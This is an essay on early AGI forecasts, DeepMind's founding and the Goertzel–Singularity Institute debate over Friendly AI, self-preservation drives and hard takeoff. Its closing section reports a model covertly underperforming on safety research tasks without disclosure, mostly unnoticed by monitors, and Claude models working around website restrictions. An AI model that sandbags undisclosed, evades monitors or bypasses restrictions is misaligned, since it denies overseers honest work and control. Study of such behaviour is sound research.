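Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, which provides predictions from people who did not give Summit talks. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported that eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked in companies or independent research groups, and all but four did AI research. They estimated when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third grader (aged eight or nine), do science worthy of a Nobel prize and exceed human intelligence.

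AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median dates for passing the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Individual answers varied widely. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a blog post with the same title as the authors' article, reports that 42% of the participants expected a pass within ten to twenty years. Elhefnawy (2010), in another post of that name, wrote that fifteen of the 21 participants expected one by the 2040s, but that a significant share answered "never" to some milestones, above all superhuman AI.

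The participants also disagreed about the order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities in conversation. Another pointed out that advances in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a third grader.

The survey asked how $100 billion a year in funding would change the predicted dates, although a typing error made this $1 billion in some places. Participants changed their dates by only a few years. Several thought that so much money would slow research by drawing people into administration, and several recommended modest grants to many groups rather than a crash programme. Goertzel and colleagues judged this scepticism sincere because the participants stood to gain from the funding. This was the survey's most awkward result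 for Goertzel, because it conflicted with his claim that concerted funding could bring AGI within a decade.

In the full paper, *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) reported that a majority of participants favoured combining several methods over relying on one. Ben Goertzel, who had helped to found the conference, took this approach himself. Answers about risk varied widely. Four participants put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60%, whether the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company.

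People who go to an AGI conference have usually decided already that AGI is worth working on, so they are likely to predict earlier dates for it than the field as a whole. AI Impacts made this criticism, and an older poll supports it. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of a group of academic researchers said that computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results broadly agreed with this poll, which is a generous reading. However, the 2006 question set a higher bar, since a machine could be generally intelligent without simulating every aspect of human intelligence.

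### How DeepMind found its first big investor

Hassabis and Legg were starting an AGI company, DeepMind, with Mustafa Suleyman, and they came to the 2010 Summit partly because Hassabis hoped to interest Peter Thiel, who funded the event. Hodson reported that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation. Hassabis's opening slide showed the company's name and logo for the first time in public.

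According to Business Insider India's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), Hassabis told The New York Times that he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel and knew that Thiel loved chess. At a party in Thiel's home, Hassabis talked about the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same but have very different strengths. Thiel invited the founders back the next day. According to *Book Review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg had brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Thiel.

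These accounts are consistent. The Summit gave the founders access to Thiel, through a man who thought AGI could end humanity, and they won his investment in private meetings. Hodson put Thiel's share at £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised, which at the exchange rate of the time was close to the $2.25 million the newspaper reported. DeepMind officially began on 15 November 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014.

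DeepMind nearly ran out of money before it succeeded. In a conversation that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school, Hassabis recalled that the company's early program went months without winning a single point at the video game Pong. It saw only the pixels on the screen and had to learn everything else by trial and error. He wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. It learned by going over past experiences repeatedly, which Hodson likened to the replay during sleep that Hassabis had described at the Summit.

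### The forecasts in December 2026

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2006–2009 | Positive Singularity in 2016, with a concerted effort | Did not happen; the effort he wanted did not come |
| Goertzel, early 2007 | AGI by 2020 with funding, perhaps by 2012 through Novamente | Did not happen; same condition |
| Voss, 2007 | AGI before 2017, quite likely before 2012 | Wrong |
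| Arel, 2009 | AGI by about 2019 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2007 | AGI before 2030 | Still possible, and some say it has happened |
| AGI-09 participants | Even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040 | Probably too late |

In the biggest AI event of 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The program could only play Go. Goertzel's forecasts are conditional, which makes them hard to refute but also less informative than Voss's, which anyone could check.

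Whether AGI exists now depends on the definition. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." A week after the release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objected that neither man had defined AGI or given a test for it. Goertzel chairs the society's board, so the objection was partly the older AGI builders' judgment of their successors.

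The society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed. In ARC-AGI-3, a program must explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It also scored 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra then helped to formalise and check it. The society rightly added that one system's achievement does not show what another can do.

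For Turing's imitation game, the society cited evidence from earlier GPT models. The AGI-09 participants' median date of 2040 therefore looks at least fourteen years too late, although when participants asked, the organisers had encouraged them to imagine an hour's conversation, which is harder than the usual five minutes. Overall, the society held that no generally accepted test for AGI exists, and that nobody had tried Astra on some of the proposed tests.

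Researchers disagree for the same reason. Musser interviewed several of them for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in Scientific American in September 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued that AGI came with the first large language models, which were general even though they were not very good. He had made that case in 2023 with Peter Norvig, who at the 2007 Summit had questioned whether progress was accelerating. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thought a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Goertzel used Astra and found that it worked faster than he did, but that it did nothing he couldn't do himself and lacked a creative spark.

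If AGI means handling a wide range of problems at about the human level, Astra has a strong claim. But Goertzel also wanted originality, and Bach wanted efficient learning. DeepMind's founders have also kept predicting later dates. In June 2026 Hassabis told his Stanford audience to expect AGI in about 2030, plus or minus a year, and by October he reportedly expected it within two to three years. In November Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than half, provisionally 65%.

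The strongest systems came from large neural networks, an approach Goertzel rated poorly in a 2010 essay. He was closer to right about money than most of the people he surveyed, since vast investment did speed up progress. But it went mainly to one family of methods, which several respondents had advised against. Language models can now call on other programs where they are weak, somewhat like the combined designs most AGI-09 participants favoured, though a single large network still performs most of the task.

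Goertzel and Adams had also assumed that an AI needed a body, at least a virtual one, and a childhood among people. Hassabis's company trained its programs in games. He told the Stanford audience that his one scientific surprise in fifteen years was how well transformers, the networks behind language models, learned language from the internet without acting in any world. He suspects that they get some contact with the world indirectly, through the people who rate their answers during training.

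## The disagreement over Friendly AI

Goertzel and the Singularity Institute agreed that AGI would probably arrive this century and that it could destroy humanity. The Institute wanted a reliable design for Friendly AI before anyone built AGI, while Goertzel wanted to build simple AGI systems first and learn from them how to make later ones safe.

### The Institute's case

Bailey reported from the 2007 Summit that the Institute's chief goal was to ensure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to people. Yudkowsky gave a talk there called "The Challenge of Friendly AI" and explained his reasoning at length in essays from the same decade.

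His argument started from the variety of possible minds. In 2007 he showed the Summit audience a slide about the mistake of judging AI on a purely human scale, and Corwin noted that he usually thought about a broad spectrum of potential minds. Human kindness has a particular evolutionary history, so an AI without that history would have to get its kindness from its designers.

Friendly AI is hard to build because an AI can satisfy a goal in a way its designers would hate. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that produces tiny smiley faces when its designers wanted happy people. He proposed that the AI should instead work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act on the wishes they had in common. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he ruled out programming his own moral opinions directly into the AI. He wanted an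 AI that could rewrite itself many times with a guarantee that its goals would survive.

Yudkowsky had once been in more of a hurry, but in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) he described realising that he did not know how to build AI safely and had to stop. He wrote that nature could still kill someone who had done everything he was supposed to do. He also rejected the idea of building an AGI and adding the ethics later, writing that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI."

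By 2009, the Institute's Summit talks were partly about how people should think about such risks. An attendee reported in the Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* that Yudkowsky spoke about human cognitive biases and Salamon about how long to spend deciding what to think about.

### Omohundro's four drives

Steve Omohundro, whose company was working on self-improving AI, gave the Institute's side some of its most useful theory. In his Summit talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that such systems would become more alike as they improved, whatever their initial design.

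Omohundro reasoned that irrational preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro had once watched a bird attack its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution removes such weaknesses only in situations that animals meet, but a self-improving AI would look for them in advance. He cited a theorem that an agent with no such weaknesses must maximise expected utility, which means it gives every outcome a value, weights the values by probability and picks the action with the highest average.

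Almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and energy. Omohundro therefore expected four drives in nearly every agent with goals: to use resources efficiently, to preserve itself, to acquire more resources and to find creative ways of reaching its goals. A chess program would resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while off, and it might seek a spaceship to collect resources. Omohundro feared that the first three drives could produce an "obsessive paranoid sociopath".

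He did not think this was inevitable. An agent could act against a drive if its goals gave it a reason to, and people could still choose those goals. He wanted people from outside technology to help.

### Goertzel's version of the argument

In October 2010 Goertzel wrote about his own AGI project on his blog, and commenters influenced by the Institute told him they hoped it would fail. One compared building an AGI without being sure of its safety to committing the Holocaust. He responded with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel had found no clear argument for it in print, so he assembled one from what he had heard and read:

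1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon stop respecting human values at all.
3. Once AGI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely. The AGI would improve itself so fast that people could hardly stop it.
4. A hard takeoff is very likely to produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

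Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. Two years later he debated them with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). He asked the Institute to repudiate the idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that the idea was common at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it.

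### Random minds and stupid goals

Goertzel found the first premise "reasonably plausible". He suggested that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings, but he was no surer of this than of the opposite.

In the LessWrong discussion of the *Scary Idea* post, one member argued that an AGI would gain more from long cooperation with people than from destroying them. Another pointed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that you can gain by trading even with someone who is worse at everything, since nobody can do everything at once. But the principle assumes that the stronger party can't turn the weaker one into something more useful. If an AGI could build better workers out of people's atoms, it would have little reason to trade with them.

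Goertzel's better answer was that nobody plans to build a random mind. When Salamon used the random-mind argument in a class Goertzel was teaching at Rutgers in 2010, he replied that he wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it in a caring way. Software supports his point, since we can infer little about the programs people write from the fact that random code nearly always crashes or gets stuck in a loop. The first premise may still be true, but on its own it is no reason to fear a project like OpenCog. The Institute needed to show that builders who aimed for friendliness would still fail to achieve it.

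Goertzel also doubted that a superintelligence could stay devoted to a "stupid" goal, such as reshaping every molecule in the universe into Mickey Mouse. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel accepted that this might be true in principle. His "Interdependency Thesis" held that, in practice, intelligence and goals strongly affect each other. He expected a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of pi to end up with a less idiotic goal.

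Muehlhauser replied that an AI would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had, and so would normally keep them. A reader added that pi was a bad example, because some people happily spend their lives on it. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument, though he thought the Institute had none either. He suspected that pursuing explicit goals takes so much computation that real minds rely partly on other processes, and that their goals drift as a result. This isn't very reassuring, because an AGI that could drift away from a goal involving Mickey Mouse could also drift away from the friendly goals Goertzel gave it.

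### Whether human value is fragile

Goertzel answered the second premise by pointing out that human value has changed throughout history, already takes many forms and will keep changing alongside technology. He therefore considered human value fairly robust.

This seems to miss the Institute's point. People's values have changed, but the people who held them all had human brains and human needs. The Institute worried about leaving out something important when transferring values to a mind that had neither. A LessWrong member also objected to how Goertzel worded the premise. This member thought the difficulty was getting roughly human values into an AGI at all, before they could diverge.

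Kaj Sotala, who was working for the Institute, most directly tried to answer Goertzel's plan in a draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012). He conceded that Goertzel's complaint about random minds was valid, but set out to show that even a carefully raised, human-like AGI would probably be unfriendly. To act on people's intentions, he argued, an AGI needs the concepts that make up those intentions. Human behaviour fits many versions of each concept, and an AGI without human habits of learning would probably acquire one slightly different from the human version. It might then exploit the difference with catastrophic results. Its concepts would also be hard to inspect, so an AGI that seemed Friendly might not be.

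A commenter called XiXiDu asked why an AGI clever enough to be dangerous would misunderstand a request like "Make people happy." Sotala answered that an AGI does not interpret its programming as a person interprets an order, because the AGI is its programming. People know that evolution gave them hunger for a purpose, but they do not stop being hungry when eating no longer serves that purpose. He added that if he discovered he was a robot built to further a scientist's goals, he wouldn't want to adopt those goals.

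Today's language models usually interpret such requests as people mean them, which weakens Sotala's claim about concepts. His reply to XiXiDu is unaffected, because an AGI could understand what its makers wanted and still have different goals. The second premise therefore remains fairly plausible despite Goertzel's answer. But Sotala also assumed that small differences in concepts would quickly become drastic ones, and the draft's critics thought he needed much more precise definitions to prove that.

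### How likely a hard takeoff is

Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff could happen, and he later wrote the article "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable". In the *Scary Idea* post he said he could not estimate the odds with any confidence. He thought a takeoff was very unlikely before an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress up to that level to be fairly gradual.

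The Institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky had already debated the economist Robin Hanson, online in late 2008 and in person in 2011, about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson was sceptical that a single unnoticed machine could overtake the rest of the world within a month.

Goertzel's answer suggests that early systems are less dangerous, but it doesn't rule out a later takeoff. His plan depended on this distinction, since researchers can learn from artificial toddlers only if the systems remain at that level for a while. Public AI systems have improved over several years in many visible steps, much as he expected. This record is weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do most AI research itself.

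### What a takeoff would lead to

Goertzel had no strong sense of how a hard takeoff would end if it began with an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven friendly. He thought the result would depend on features of the AGI that researchers had not yet identified.

Muehlhauser relied on arguments like Omohundro's. He reasoned that an intelligent system makes plans to reach its goals, so it will seek whatever helps with most plans, and that a superhuman one would find ways around any rules its designers had added to prevent this. Goertzel objected that Bostrom, who had developed the argument further, claimed only that certain aims would be useful for a "wide range" of goals, which doesn't make them likely in the particular AGIs people will build.

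He also thought Omohundro's reasoning depended on evolution, and so applied only if many separate AIs competed for resources. This does not fit the 2007 talk, in which Omohundro contrasted self-improving systems with evolved ones and derived the drives from a single agent's attempts to stop wasting resources. Elsewhere in the dialogue, Goertzel made the better objection that the mathematical case for perfectly rational reasoning assumes far more computing power than any real mind has. A real AI could not find and remove every weakness, so it might never become the ideal agent of Omohundro's theorem. But an imperfect AI could still notice that being switched off would prevent it from finishing a task.

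Goertzel's doubts about the third and fourth premises defeat the claim that AGI without a proof is almost certain to kill everyone, because that claim holds only if both premises are nearly certain. They are much weaker evidence that his own project was safe. For illustration, if a hard takeoff had a 50% chance of happening, and a 50% chance of ending in extinction once it happened, the overall risk would be 25%, which is far from certainty but still enormous.

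According to Goertzel, people at the Institute tended to fall back on this kind of argument when he challenged them. Salamon told him that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel thought it dishonest to announce near-certain doom and then defend a much milder claim. His complaint was fair, but the milder claim can still justify a good deal of caution.

He replied that delay could also lead to deaths, because AGI could cure diseases and help people manage other dangerous technologies. He also argued that in a democracy, a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes a very strong argument or a lot of hysteria. The first reply is a real reason against delay, but the second describes how societies make decisions and has no bearing on whether the project is dangerous.

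### Why he doubted that anyone could prove safety

Even if the premises were true, Goertzel did not think a proof of safety was feasible. Mathematicians can prove things about an idealised computer, but a real one obeys physical laws that scientists may later revise. "Friendliness" is also too vague to put into a theorem. People understand values largely through empathy, habit and experience, and Goertzel thought an AGI would learn them best by interacting with people, though this would not guarantee that it did. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be unpredictable to some degree.

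GOLEM, a system designed to modify itself heavily while keeping its original goals, was the closest Goertzel came to a provable design. He thought it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had published, but it needed far too much computation to be built in the near future. This supports his view that provability and practicality conflict, though one impractical design can't show that every provable design would be impractical.

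### The alternatives he offered

Goertzel's main alternative was an experimental programme. Researchers would build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics and thinking, and develop a theory of both from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technologies from getting out of control.

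Muehlhauser and Salamon had suggested in a paper that a Nanny would probably need goals that survived radical self-modification, which is the same problem Friendly AI has to solve. Goertzel replied that a Nanny could be considerably more intelligent than people without being built to rewrite itself radically. Muehlhauser doubted this, since he expected any advanced AI to try to improve itself, but he thought the idea deserved several papers.

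Goertzel proposed basing an AGI's goals on Coherent Aggregated Volition, which would combine what people value now into a consistent whole. Yudkowsky's version tried to predict what people would value if they were wiser. Goertzel called Yudkowsky's idea "incredibly infeasible", but he did not claim that his own was guaranteed to work or neatly formalised.

In "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" (2012), Goertzel and Joel Pitt gave up on guaranteeing that an AGI would be friendly and suggested ways to make it more likely. They wanted an AGI to learn ethics through several kinds of memory at once, so that remembered events, general principles and practised habits support one another, which they called ethical synergy. They also wanted early self-improvement to happen slowly, with heavy human involvement. Another of their nine suggestions, which the Institute would almost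 certainly have rejected, was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

Sotala's draft identified a weak point in the experimental programme. Good behaviour in an artificial toddler is evidence of how the adult will behave only if the toddler's values persist as it develops, and researchers may be unable to check this by inspecting the system's internals. Goertzel worried more about malicious people misusing early AGI than about a hard takeoff, but an open-source project would give those people access too.

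### Other builders' views

Shane Legg took the risk more seriously than Goertzel did but doubted the Institute's strategy. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he warned Yudkowsky that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so he thought a small group that insisted on solving it first would lose the race and have little effect on the future.

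Yudkowsky answered that work on Friendly AI is a kind of AGI research that rules out the unstable designs. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that there was no point in getting somewhere faster without knowing that the outcome would be good. Neither reply solves Legg's problem, because a careful group does not protect anyone if a careless one finishes first. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg, who had already co-founded DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good model of this.

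Barney Pell supported the Institute for a more modest reason. He told the 2007 audience that nobody could predict exactly when AI would bring profound change, so it made sense to discuss the subject early.

The roboticist David Hanson gave a 2010 Summit talk called "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I." MIRI lists only audio recordings of this talk and of the panel that Goertzel, Yudkowsky and Legg shared that year with the psychologist John Tooby.

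### The dispute since 2025

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title nearly summarizes the Scary Idea. Goertzel responded with the essay "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong".

By then companies were training AI systems on human writing and human feedback, which is closer to Goertzel's idea of teaching values than to a proof. Their results bear most directly on the second premise. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (November 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's work on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the tasks as AI capabilities research, but only about 10% when it presented them as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

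OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but did not find the exact cause. It thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. If the doubts were responsible, the model had learned something like scruples but not the honesty that should go with them. That would be a mild case of what the Institute feared, values that are nearly right but still lead to deception, though it would not show that such errors are fatal. OpenAI discovered the behaviour by studying a working system, as Goertzel recommended, but only after building a very capable one.

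*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) also bears on the fourth premise. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Muehlhauser had predicted that a superhuman AGI would get around rules that obstructed its goals, and these much weaker systems already did so in a small way. However, Anthropic judged the impact minimal, and getting past an obstacle to finish a task falls far short of resisting shutdown or seizing resources.
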